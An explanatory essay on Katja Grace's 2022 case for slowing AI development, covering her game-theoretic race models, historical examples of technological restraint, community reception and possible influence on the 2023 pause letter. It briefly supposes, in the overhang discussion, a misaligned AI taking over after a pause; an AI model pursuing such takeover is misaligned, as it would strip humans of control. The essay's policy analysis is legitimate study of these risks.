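# Katja Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI" and the AI pause campaigns of 2023

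## What did Grace argue, and what was she arguing against?

On 22 December 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future effects of artificial intelligence, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She wrote it for people who already believed that AI posed an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and she asked why so few of them had seriously considered slowing AI down. In the five months that followed, a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute issued an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a shutdown in TIME magazine, and Joep Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI. It is uncertain how far the essay contributed to these events, partly because Grace recommended much less than the campaigners did.

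Grace is co-founder and lead researcher of AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence on questions such as when human-level AI might arrive and how much warning people would get. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. Her background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, and her interest in game theory shows in the essay. She wrote as a member of the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and writers, many in or near Berkeley, who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI.

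### The view she opposed

That community had long focused on alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Grace opens with a mock dialogue in which some people say that AI might kill everyone, so they should design a godlike, perfectly good AI first. After a decade and a half, they find this hard and give up. When someone else asks about stopping anyone from building the dangerous kind, they dismiss the idea as delusional because it would require coordinating a great many people.

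Grace knew the joke was a little unfair. She acknowledged that many people in the community tried not to speed AI up, that some wanted to steer effort towards safer kinds of research, and that others had plans for later coordination. She also warned that she was one person with a limited view of a large community. But she saw no one explicitly trying to slow AI down now.

The objections Grace had met were mostly that slowing down AI would be futile, hostile or extreme. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a related but more formal version of the futility argument in 2014. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On hostility, Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail and to leave AI researchers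 thinking of safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". The charge of extremism was vaguer, and she guessed that the phrase "slow down AI" made people picture sabotage or terrorism and then, understandably, stop thinking about it.

She also suspected some less admirable motives. People who expect advanced AI to bring very long lives may not want to die just before it arrives, and building minds out of mathematics is absorbing work. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a blog post from her organisation, AI Impacts, argues that safety researchers and the people building AI shared a goal. Both groups thought humanity should aim for a technological utopia, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with at least the breadth of human ability) was the best tool for getting there. They disagreed about how hard alignment would be. On this account, safety researchers resembled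 environmentalists who want oil pipelines to leak less but seldom campaign to shut down the oil industry.

The fullest statement of the case against slowing down came from the blogger Scott Alexander in August 2022, in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Grace boils it down to three objections:

- **A lost arms race.** An arms race is a contest in which each side builds because it would lose by holding back while the other builds. Pressure from safety advocates would mostly slow American companies, and the most careful of those, so that reckless builders elsewhere would get there first.
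- **Impossible coordination.** Escaping the race would take agreement across the whole world, including countries that are large, frightening and hard to talk to.
- **Betrayal of friends.** People at AI companies are friends of the AI safety community, and their goodwill helps to ensure that the companies take safety seriously.

Alexander's original argument was sharper than the summary. He pointed out that people worried about AI risk had helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a shaming campaign would do the most harm to the companies most responsive to shame. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048, and admitted that he had made up at least the first two dates. But when he told AI policy people that a deal with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than alignment, and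 he conceded the point.

### What she claimed

Grace's central claim was that people should do a decent amount of thinking before writing off the whole idea of slowing AI research. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow any of it, but thought the first guess should be "probably". Even in her conclusion, she "could go either way" on near-term measures, and tentatively said yes.

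Grace's firmest view was that people working on AI alignment were inconsistent in how they responded to difficulty. They met the enormous difficulties of alignment with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, but treated the difficulties of restraint (deliberately not building AI systems thought dangerous, or building them more slowly) as a reason to stop thinking about it. Yet the alignment plan required someone to design a safe version of a machine capable of taking over the world before anyone else designed an unsafe one. She found it far from obvious that slowing AI was much harder than that.

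This argument does little more than shift the burden of proof. Two projects can be equally hard while one is a much better use of a given person's time. A mathematician, for example, may make a poor lobbyist. But the argument does defeat the objection that restraint is too ambitious, which is what Grace was complaining about.

Grace also used "slowing down" in three senses. It could mean a general fall in the speed of AI progress, for example from a drop in funding. It could mean moving people and money from riskier work to other work, for instance away from very large models. Or it could mean halting a category of work until researchers had strong confidence in its safety, which might be never if the system was intrinsically unsafe. Only the halt resembles a pause as the 2023 campaigns used the word. A reader who favoured a change in what funders pay for could therefore agree with Grace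 and still think a pause was a terrible idea.

### Technologies held back

Grace begins her reply to the charge of futility with machines that nobody builds because they are worthless, such as one that sprays excrement in the user's eyes. She argues that if unaligned superintelligence would very probably destroy its makers, it is worthless too, and people would build it only by mistake.

Grace listed about ten areas where she guessed that worries over safety or ethics had drastically slowed something of real economic value. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work and then adopted guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. The list also includes nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering,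 genetically modified food and human cloning. Her most telling example is the genetic modification of humans, which countries barely pursue even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. When someone in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

She added that economic forces can be weak even where nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

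Grace offered the list as guesswork and said that she lacked time to extend it. Her organisation later tried to do the job properly. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for cases in which someone gave up a large gain because of harm that would fall on other people. By October 2023 its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, held three investigated cases:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
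|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they are good evidence that people sometimes forgo a technology despite large incentives to pursue it. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a country that abstained in any of the three cases would have little reason to fear domination by a rival that went ahead, and that fear is the core of the arms race objection. Human genetic modification is a closer parallel, though any advantage from it would take a generation to arrive.

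Grace suggested ways to slow AI that did not involve terrorism. People could decline to work on advancing AI or to fund it, and persuade researchers, funders and chip makers to do the same. They could write opinion pieces and science fiction, or build demonstrations of the danger. AI companies could agree in advance on precautions for particular situations, including pausing a line of research. Governments could restrict the supply of computing power through regulation and trade. Journals could register a discovery but withhold its details, as the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

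### Is it an arms race?

Grace answers the arms race objection with a series of games in which two sides each choose whether to build or pass. In the ordinary arms race, a side loses one unit by building, and if it builds alone, it takes the other side's ten. Building is then the better choice whatever the other side does. A side that builds gains 9 instead of 0 if the other passes, and loses 1 instead of 10 if the other builds. So both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had, which game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma.

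She then changes one rule to create what she calls the suicide race. If anyone builds, everything is destroyed and each side loses its ten units, so nobody gains by building, even against a rival who builds. Anyone who thinks misaligned AI means near-certain death is in this game and has no reason to race just because others are building.

Few people are that pessimistic, so the chance of catastrophe in her last game, the safety-or-suicide race, is 50% if anyone builds. A side that builds alone loses one unit by building and has even odds of losing or gaining ten, for an average of minus 1. The other side loses ten, whether to the catastrophe or to the winner. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, and each loses one unit on top of an even chance of losing ten.

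| Game | Both pass | Both build | One builds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 each | −1 each | +9 to the builder, −10 to the other |
| Suicide race | 0 each | −11 each | −11 to the builder, −10 to the other |
| Safety-or-suicide race, 50% chance of ruin | 0 each | −6 each | −1 to the builder, −10 to the other |

In the bottom row, each side does best by copying the other. If the other side passes, passing gives 0 and building gives minus 1. If the other side builds, building gives minus 6 and passing gives minus 10.

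Grace observes that this becomes the arms race again when the odds of ruin are low and the suicide race when they are high. She does not say where the changes come, but they can be calculated from her numbers. If the chance of ruin is *p*, a side that builds alone can expect 9 − 20*p*, which is better than the 0 from not building only when *p* is below 45%. A side that builds when its rival does can expect −1 − 10*p*, which is better than the −10 from not building only when *p* is below 90%. So a self-interested side should always build when the chance of ruin is below 45%, copy its rival between 45% and 90%, and never build above 90%.

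Copying is difficult in practice because each side has to guess what the other will do. With the same numbers and a 50% chance of ruin, passing is the better bet only if a side thinks the chance of its rival building is below 20%. Grace saw this problem and did not recommend passing and hoping against an opponent known to be racing, but she thought it was a good strategy in theory when the two sides can talk.

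She also warned that "all these parameters are made up", and gave the example that human extinction is not merely ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. The median machine learning researcher in a survey she cites put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%, and at that risk her numbers favor building whatever the rival does. But her numbers also treat extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold drops from 45% to about 8%. The upper threshold stays at 90%, because once the rival builds, the danger exists whether or not anyone else does. Treating extinction as worse therefore strengthens the case for holding back together, but not for holding back alone. That last result assumes that a second builder adds no danger, and when Grace restated her argument in Time in 2023, she listed extra danger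 from additional racers among the things that could change the game.

Grace also built a more detailed model in a spreadsheet, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one of her settings, a side does best by putting everything into safety, even though this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. The other assumptions seem to favor racing. Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in something mediocre, and the rival is putting everything into speed and is somewhat likelier to misuse a victory. Safety is still the better choice because half of the safety work carries over to the rival, and a rival's victory with some safety is worth more than the side's own victory without it. The result depends mostly on that carry-over. Grace has an imaginary friend object that the rival might not use the research, and she doesn't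 really dispute this. She thought the models "probably aren't very good" and used them only to argue that it is unclear whether going faster helps.

One objection is that AI companies are racing, whatever the payoffs. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replies that people may race even when racing does not serve them, just as chess champions can play chess fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. In the Time article, however, she allowed that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care far more than the public about which company wins. Racing could therefore serve them even if it is a disaster for everyone else.

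### Coordination and friendship

Alexander's second objection assumes that coordination means a treaty that every party is tempted to break. Grace thought the world had done reasonably well even at that kind of coordination, as with nuclear non-proliferation, but most of her examples are more ordinary. Humanity coordinates to eat almost no sand, because eating it is in almost nobody's interest and almost everybody knows that. People avoid Victorian dress, though many find it handsome, because wearing it would break a social norm. If advanced AI is bad for whoever builds it, spreading good information could achieve much of what a treaty would. If that failed, stigma might spread, or governments with similar interests might separately adopt similar rules.

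People avoid eating sand because they agree that it is bad for them, but there is no such agreement about the odds of ruin from AI, which determine which of Grace's games is being played. Grace was optimistic that people could be persuaded. Strangers, including a make-up artist and a driver in Santiago, seemed to take the danger seriously when she raised it. She guessed, admitting she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would bring a decent slowdown. In response to the objection that China stands in the way, she argued that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

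Grace rejected the charge that pressing for caution betrayed AI researchers. She argued that they do not want to destroy the world either, and that many of them already thought the risk serious, so pressing for caution was a way of cooperating with them. She also argued that they had no moral right to endanger everyone else. If people were worried that AI companies would retaliate, she wanted them to say "we might get punished" and to stop calling it defection, which implies that the cautious side is in the wrong. She added that only people who are friends with AI researchers could betray that friendship, so the objection gives most of the world, which is outside the AI safety community, no reason to keep quiet.

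This argument is stronger on the ethics than on the practical risks. Alexander was concerned about losing funding for safety teams, access to the latest models, and the goodwill of the young researchers the field hoped to recruit. Giving that risk a better name does not reduce it, but letting outsiders do the campaigning might, provided AI researchers could tell the outsiders from the AI safety community.

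### What a delay would buy

Yudkowsky had argued that if the leading companies held back, others would reach the same dangerous point a year or two later. Grace suspected that regulation and public distaste often cause much longer delays, but she defended even a one-year delay. Alignment research would continue during that year, international politics might shift, and public opinion can move quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. She was also not worried about regulators' ignorance, since badly made rules slow industries down all the time. That reasoning holds if the only goal is to slow AI down, but she did not address the possibility that clumsy rules could slow alignment research as well.

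Grace left one group of objections to slowing down unresolved. Fast progress now might be safer if it makes later progress smoother. Safety research might go better with more advanced systems to study, in which case people should save their limited ability to slow progress for later. Or progress might depend on money and hardware that keep accumulating during a slowdown, which would make progress faster afterwards. Grace knew of no decisive analysis of these arguments and did not attempt one, but her impression was that "they could basically all go either way".

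## Did the essay change what AI safety researchers would discuss?

Grace wrote that neglecting the option of slowing down AI seemed like an error to her and "lately, to a bunch of other people". She had also argued the case in person for many months, and had the impression that people moved towards her views over that time. Opinion was already shifting when she published, and she may have caused some of the shift herself.

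### Before December 2022

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community writes. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) The post was sincerely pessimistic despite its joking title. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises Yudkowsky as thinking that humanity was very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody had a strategy that could plausibly work. Yudkowsky thought people should aim to maximise the log odds of survival, and should do so by thinking of the task as dying with dignity. Log odds measure proportional changes in the odds, so going from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%. Ladish took the diagnosis and the aim as given, but found the "dignity" mindset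 depressing.

None of this called for restraint. In November 2021 an anonymous questioner suggested to Yudkowsky that the underlying problem was humanity's failure to coordinate on not building AGI. He replied that the problem was technical at any remotely plausible level of coordination. But if alignment was going to fail, difficulty was no longer a good reason to ignore the alternatives. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* was on LessWrong by 9 April. In the discussion there, someone suggested that MIRI could have kept working on alignment, since that was what it did best, while telling everyone else to try something different.

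On 5 April someone using the name lc posted "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like". lc compared the situation to Israel's efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, but proposed using outreach to get the top AGI researchers to stop. Grace credits this post with pointing out that the subject was close to taboo.

The comments under lc's post suggest that only some people felt the taboo. Some readers recognised the inhibition at once. Others said they had discussed the idea for years. lc then withdrew the word "taboo", saying only that the idea had met a lot of "weird resistance". One reader saw how many people agreed with the post and wondered whether the consensus against slowing down had ever been real.

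Eight months before Grace's essay appeared, another commenter changed sides after arguing against slowing down for years. They had argued that governments barely limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists are nearly unanimous, and that AI was in a worse position because it had no experts outside the industry, as if the only authorities on the climate were petroleum engineers. On this view, safety advocates had to win over the industry, and calls for a ban would antagonise it. The commenter changed their mind because they now expected AGI around 2030 instead of 2040, and because they no longer counted on slowing down becoming easier as the danger became more obvious.

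Years later Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, wrote in a forum comment that the field had been almost fully united for about twenty years behind building safe superintelligence and not bothering to coordinate a pause. Dai dated the end of that consensus to "Death With Dignity". Apart from Dai's own posts, the closest thing to an exception Dai could find was a lukewarm 2013 essay by the writer Brian Tomasik. Another commenter who had looked for early pause advocacy found the anonymous questioner of 2021, lc's post and Grace's essay.

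One reply to Dai offered two reasons for the long silence. Researchers had not expected computing power to be a bottleneck, so a ban would have needed very intrusive enforcement. They had also expected AI to go from impressive to superintelligent too quickly for the public to react. Dai objected that the researcher Paul Christiano and many others had never believed these things but had not called for a pause either. The assumption that the public would have no time to react looked much less plausible once millions of people were using ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three weeks before Grace's essay. Any change in what researchers would discuss around that date may therefore be due to ChatGPT rather than the essay.

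### What readers said it did

The fullest testimony comes from LessWrong's review of its 2022 posts, held in the winter of 2023–24. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* asked reviewers how a post had affected them, their thinking and their actions. One reviewer of Grace's essay found its influence a bit hard to judge, but their best guess was that it had been "very" influential. They recalled that around the time it was published, they and many others made a pretty large shift in strategy, and slowing AI became a much more common goal.

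The reviewer's account is good evidence that a shift took place, since they were part of it, but weaker evidence about the cause, because they rely mostly on the timing. They also don't describe being converted by the essay. They had read a draft about a year and a half earlier, so around mid-2022, and had been very hesitant about its core strategy. Looking back, they thought most of the arguments were good but that their hesitation had reflected something important.

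The reviewer worried about what came afterwards. They considered technological progress the main force behind humanity's success, so they wanted a very strong presumption against stopping almost any technology. Yet they saw people increasingly arguing that AI would eliminate jobs, damage romantic relationships, violate copyright or spread disinformation. The reviewer thought anyone who accepts those as reasons to stop AI should oppose a huge share of technological progress. They were tempted to ally with people who held these views, and thought an alliance was probably a good idea, but feared that their allies' beliefs would mix with their own.

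The reviewer thought Grace had engaged with such concerns pretty well, and her case does rest on the risk of extinction, which few other technologies pose. But if slowdown advocacy spread through worries about copyright and jobs, as the complaint suggests, the essay can have had only limited influence on it, because those worries were not the basis of Grace's argument.

The essay drew two other reviews. One reviewer called it "quite influential" but admitted that the review was a trivial one, written to get the essay into the final vote, which required at least one review. The other reviewer recalled suggesting to Yudkowsky in July 2021 that dangerous AI research could be made "cringe", and Yudkowsky replying that human psychology doesn't work that way. The reviewer now disagreed, arguing that people already see the genetic engineering of humans as cringe, when they could easily have found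 it exciting.

There is more direct evidence of changed minds on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. One reader had found Scott Alexander's case against slowing down really convincing until Grace's essay changed their mind. The same reader doubted her claim that strangers are easy to persuade, since their own friends and family thought they were crazy. An experienced reader who picked the essay out for wider attention had never come across her argument that calling caution "defection" makes it look more hostile than it is. These are only a few comments, though, and people whose minds an essay doesn't change have less reason to post.

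### Scores, rankings and a course

LessWrong users gave the essay 556 points. Grace's own post of it on the EA Forum received 339 points, and a link that another user had posted there earlier that day received 84. These are high scores, but people vote for posts they enjoy or already agree with. The score of lc's post is more informative, because it suggests that restraint already had a large, friendly audience before Grace published.

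LessWrong's review is meant to produce a more considered judgement. Each user has 500 points to use in rating posts as good, important or extremely important. Of 5,330 posts published in 2022, 168 reached the final vote. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists Grace's essay fourth, behind two posts by Yudkowsky and a reply to him.

| Post | Published | LessWrong points | Place in the final vote |
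|---|---|---|---|
| "Death With Dignity" | April 2022 | 344 | 2nd |
| lc's post on containment | April 2022 | 679 | 29th |
| Grace's essay | December 2022 | 556 | 4th |

lc's post has almost twice as many points as Yudkowsky's but finished 27 places below it, so popularity and perceived importance are clearly different things. Coming fourth shows that committed LessWrong users thought Grace's essay mattered, a year later. It doesn't show that the essay changed what they did. The vote was not independent of the reviews either, since the site required voters to at least skim them first, and two of the three reviews of Grace's essay called it influential. The essay had been ninth in the nomination round, according to RobertM (2023), in *The LessWrong 2022 Review: Review Phase*, and it climbed five places once the reviews were in. That may be a coincidence.

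One reviewer credited lc's post and Yudkowsky's TIME article with changing what people would discuss, and didn't mention Grace. The reviewer called lc's post "blindingly obvious" but said it had been outside the Overton window (the range of proposals people consider acceptable to discuss) for too long. They said Yudkowsky's article had smashed the window, but that lc's post came first.

TYPE III AUDIO, which publishes recordings of written work, lists the essay among the readings for the governance course of AI Safety Fundamentals, a programme that introduces newcomers to the field. An EA Forum commenter who was reading it for the programme expected great discussions at the next group meeting. Course organisers often assign texts they disagree with, so the listing doesn't imply endorsement. But newcomers who see the idea of slowing down AI on a reading list are unlikely to think of it as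 forbidden, and the essay's forum score would hardly reflect that kind of influence.

### Objections from inside the field

Some readers discussed the idea and still rejected it. One EA Forum commenter agreed with Grace's individual arguments and thought the essay deserved to be featured, but remained slightly opposed to slowing AI down. To explain why, they quoted Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind.

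Shah's first concern was overhang, an issue Grace had left open. Overhang is the unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a pause and could make later progress sudden. It would be easier for a misaligned AI to take over if it arrived after such a build-up. If the largest affordable training run grew fourfold every year, a six-month pause would allow a twofold jump when it ended, and a five-year pause would allow a jump of about a thousandfold.

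In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 podcast interview, Grace agreed that things could get worse if people slowed the visible consequences of AI but not the underlying progress. She said that a "whole new crop of arguments" like this had appeared since she wrote the essay, and that she knew of no good written account of them. She argued for delay in general because slower progress gives people time to notice problems and fix them. That benefit can be weighed against the overhang, but it doesn't remove it.

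How much the objection matters depends on how AI is slowed. Grace's essay recommended considering both restricting the supply of chips, which reduces the build-up of computing power, and moving researchers to other work, which reduces the build-up of know-how. The objection is much stronger against a halt to large training runs while chip-making and research continue.

Shah was also concerned that slowing down would penalise the most careful developers. If public pressure led to limits on computing power for AGI companies, they might restrict the companies with AGI safety teams but not those that scoff at the idea of AGI and say they are only building powerful tools. Unlike voluntary restraint, a law based on computing power could avoid this by applying to companies regardless of what they said they were building.

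Grace had heard a similar worry, that a pause would let rivals catch up with the leading company, which would then feel less able to stop at the critical moment. She told Hear This Idea that she doubted a company on the verge of such power would choose the right moment to stop, or stop for long. She thought a six-month pause now might well be longer than the one it would volunteer later, and that a first pause would give people practice and show that pausing was possible. She also thought that good intentions help very little if nobody knows how to align the system, because it will be just as dangerous whoever switches it on. This last argument holds if careful companies are no better at alignment than careless ones, but Shah's objection matters most if they are better.

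Shah also had the more personal reason that his time was limited and he thought it was better spent on alignment techniques. Grace's essay doesn't show that he was wrong about that.

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed with many of Grace's specific points but thought that they didn't fit her title. He commented within a day of publication, beneath peterhartree's *Katja Grace: Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the EA Forum post that first linked to the essay. Cutting investment in computing power, moving people to safety work, agreeing on best practices and raising the alarm are very different activities, and many of them were already happening. He would have reserved "slowing down AI" for reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys the systems. He agreed that there was little work on that, but thought that much of the essay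 corrected misconceptions about whether AI policy in general was feasible and worthwhile.

Another commenter asked whether restraint in deploying AI would slow its progress anyway, by cutting off funding. Brundage replied on 25 December that the link was weak. He said that computing had become cheaper mostly because of things other than the most powerful AI systems, such as video games and general progress in semiconductors, though he thought this might be changing. He saw plenty of room for more restraint without stopping all deployment. peterhartree's thread shows that someone at a leading AI company could agree with much of the essay and come away wanting better safety practices.

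Grace had said at the start that she was using the term broadly, so she was not inconsistent. But Brundage's point makes the essay's popularity harder to interpret. Some people who voted for it may have wanted a halt to frontier AI, and others may just have been glad to see someone defend AI policy.

### Started, sped up or recorded?

In September 2023 the EA Forum held an organised debate about pausing AI. The participants all thought that AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, still met resistance to a pause within the community. Slowing down had become an ordinary topic of debate, but the community had not adopted it as a position.

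Grace's essay can't have started that change, because lc's post, the friendly response to it and at least one considered change of mind all came in April 2022. The essay probably sped the change up. Some readers found new arguments in it, at least one dropped Alexander's objections because of it, and people who wanted to discuss restraint now had a long, careful text to cite. The size of the effect is much harder to judge, because Grace had been arguing in person and circulating a draft for months. Comparing opinion before and after 22 December would therefore miss some of her influence, and the difference would also include any effect ChatGPT had in the same weeks.

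## Did the essay shape the March 2023 pause letter or Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown?

Grace's essay came out three months before the pause letter and Yudkowsky's TIME article, so her arguments had time to reach the people behind both. But AI companies also released several striking products in those months, and the letter and the article appeared about two weeks after the most capable of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.

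| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 December 2022 | Grace publishes her essay |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 20 March 2023 | Vox publishes Sigal Samuel's article on slowing down AI |
| 22 March 2023 | Date printed on the pause letter |
| 29 March 2023 | The press reports the letter, and TIME publishes Yudkowsky's article |
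| 31 May 2023 | TIME publishes an article by Grace |

Competition between the companies was also becoming more visible. Google and the Chinese company Baidu hurried to launch rivals to Microsoft's chatbot. According to an article in The Conversation, a senior Microsoft executive described "very, very high" pressure from the chief executive to release GPT-4 and other new models quickly. People already worried about AI had plenty of reasons to speak up that spring without having read Grace's essay.

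### Grace's arguments in Vox

The essay reached the general press most clearly through the Vox article, *The case for slowing down AI* (Samuel, 2023), which gave ordinary readers much of the argument Grace had made to the AI safety community. Samuel interviewed Grace and quoted the essay at length. The article's suggestion that people "could just ... not build the doom machine" also echoes one of Grace's headings, "Averting doom by not building the doom machine".

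Samuel answers three objections in the article. The first is that technological progress is inevitable, and Samuel responds by quoting Grace's examples, including the ban on human trials of strep A vaccines and the neglect of human genetic modification. The second is the fear of losing an arms race with China. Samuel responds partly with Grace's arguments that safety work by one side makes the other side safer too and that China could propose a mutual slowdown. The third is that researchers need advanced AI to learn how to make it safe. Grace had left this open in the essay, but she told Samuel that there was already "heaps of research" to do on what happens inside existing systems.

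Samuel also borrowed Grace's idea about journals withholding details, and continued the story of Leo Szilárd's efforts to keep nuclear research quiet. Szilárd later feared a German bomb and, with Albert Einstein, wrote to urge President Roosevelt to start an American nuclear programme. His story is therefore an example of restraint that later gave way to a race.

Samuel also drew on Ajeya Cotra and Helen Toner. Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to stop making AI more powerful for five to ten years, then take a small step and wait again. Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thought the arms race story was wrong for a different reason from Grace's. According to CSET's summary, the story wrongly assumes that whoever crosses the finish line first wins. Toner compared AI to electricity, which countries put to many uses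 over a long time.

The date of Samuel's article matters because the pause letter followed so soon. *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* (holo.mg, 2023) gives it as 20 March. Another listing gives 13 March, but a full copy posted by the forum user oldschool discusses GPT-4, which came out on the 14th. That copy does not mention the pause letter. A reading group's announcement, *EA Anywhere Discussion*, combines sentences from the article with a new one about more than 1,000 people signing the letter, so Vox probably added the letter in an update. The first version seems to have argued for slowing down AI, with Grace's help, before the letter was public.

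Even so, Vox can hardly have inspired a letter dated two days later, though it may have made some readers and journalists more receptive. If Grace's essay influenced the letter itself, it probably did so through people who had read the essay or talked to her.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

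The letter also asks for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says this work would undoubtedly take longer than six months, but that the proposed pause could help create the political will for it. During the pause, companies could keep selling the systems they already had, and most AI research could continue.

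The letter gives its reasons as questions about whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away even fulfilling jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation. Grace's case rested on the last two dangers, though the text of the letter never uses the word "extinction". The first two are among the arguments that troubled one LessWrong reviewer of her essay.

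The letter's account of competition isn't distinctively Grace's either. It describes labs "locked in an out-of-control race", and the FAQ suggests that they might welcome a pause but feel pressure to keep up with one another. Grace had disputed this picture of AI as an ordinary arms race. Elsewhere in the FAQ, the institute comes much closer to her view, saying that nobody "wins" by developing a powerful system that may be uncontrollable.

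The notes list sixteen books, papers and news articles, none by Grace. They include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of language models, and a report by Joseph Carlsmith on whether AI systems would seek power. This is only weak evidence against her influence, because the notes mostly support claims about how capable or dangerous AI is, and Grace took the danger as given in her essay.

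The letter quotes OpenAI on slowing down. The company had recently written that at some point the most advanced projects should "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute" (computing power) used to create new models. The signatories reply that the time has come. OpenAI's statement is therefore a documented source for the letter's central proposal, but nobody has shown that Grace's essay was also a source.

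### Cloning and other shared examples

The letter says that society has paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects. Its examples are human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that children inherit), eugenics and gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other organisms new abilities, sometimes making them more dangerous. Grace's list includes human cloning and germline modification, but not eugenics or gain-of-function research.

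A shared example is good evidence of borrowing when it is obscure. The ban on strep A vaccine trials is obscure, so its appearance in Vox would suggest Grace as the source even if Samuel had not named her. Human cloning is a very well-known example. Karpf, who writes about the history of predictions about technology, discusses it in an essay against technological inevitability, starting from a magazine story that imagined a cloned child born in 1999. Two people looking for a technology that humanity could have pursued but mostly didn't could easily both think of cloning.

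The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA raises the same problem. Grace's essay mentions it, and the Future of Life Institute's FAQ offers it as the precedent for a pause. Grace told Hear This Idea that the episode began when some researchers were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and someone realised that the result might spread from person to person. Scientists then halted some of the work, although many of them opposed the halt. But the institute already knew about Asilomar before Grace's essay. It had held its own AI conference there in 2017, and the letter cites the resulting principles.

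The institute's leaders kept using the same examples. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, later argued in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) for an indefinite cap on the computing power used to train AI. He listed cloning, germline engineering, eugenics and advanced bioweapons as technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing. This list is closer to the letter's than to Grace's, which suggests that the institute had its own stock of examples.

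Max Tegmark, the institute's president, came closer to Grace's wording when he said on Lex Fridman's podcast in April 2023 that "this isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". Grace had called one of her games the suicide race. Tegmark may have picked up the phrase from her, directly or through someone else, but it is also an obvious play on "arms race". He also said it after the letter came out.

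### Who wrote the letter, and why people signed

According to the FAQ, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign.

Some of the people involved were well placed to know the essay. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, worked at DeepMind, and Nate Soares, a signatory, was executive director of MIRI, where AI Impacts is based. But these connections are not evidence that anyone used the essay, and none of the drafters is known to have credited Grace.

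In Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, an interview about six months later, Tegmark said his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down AI. He saw "a huge amount of pent up anxiety" among people who kept quiet for fear of being called Luddite scaremongers. He said that AI had progressed much faster than many people expected, and that GPT-4 had mastered language decades ahead of most predictions.

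Grace had said almost the same thing about the AI safety community, including that people feared looking like Luddites. If her essay had already made the subject easier to discuss there, it may have helped the institute find supporters. But Tegmark was describing a much wider group, and he attributed the timing to the technology.

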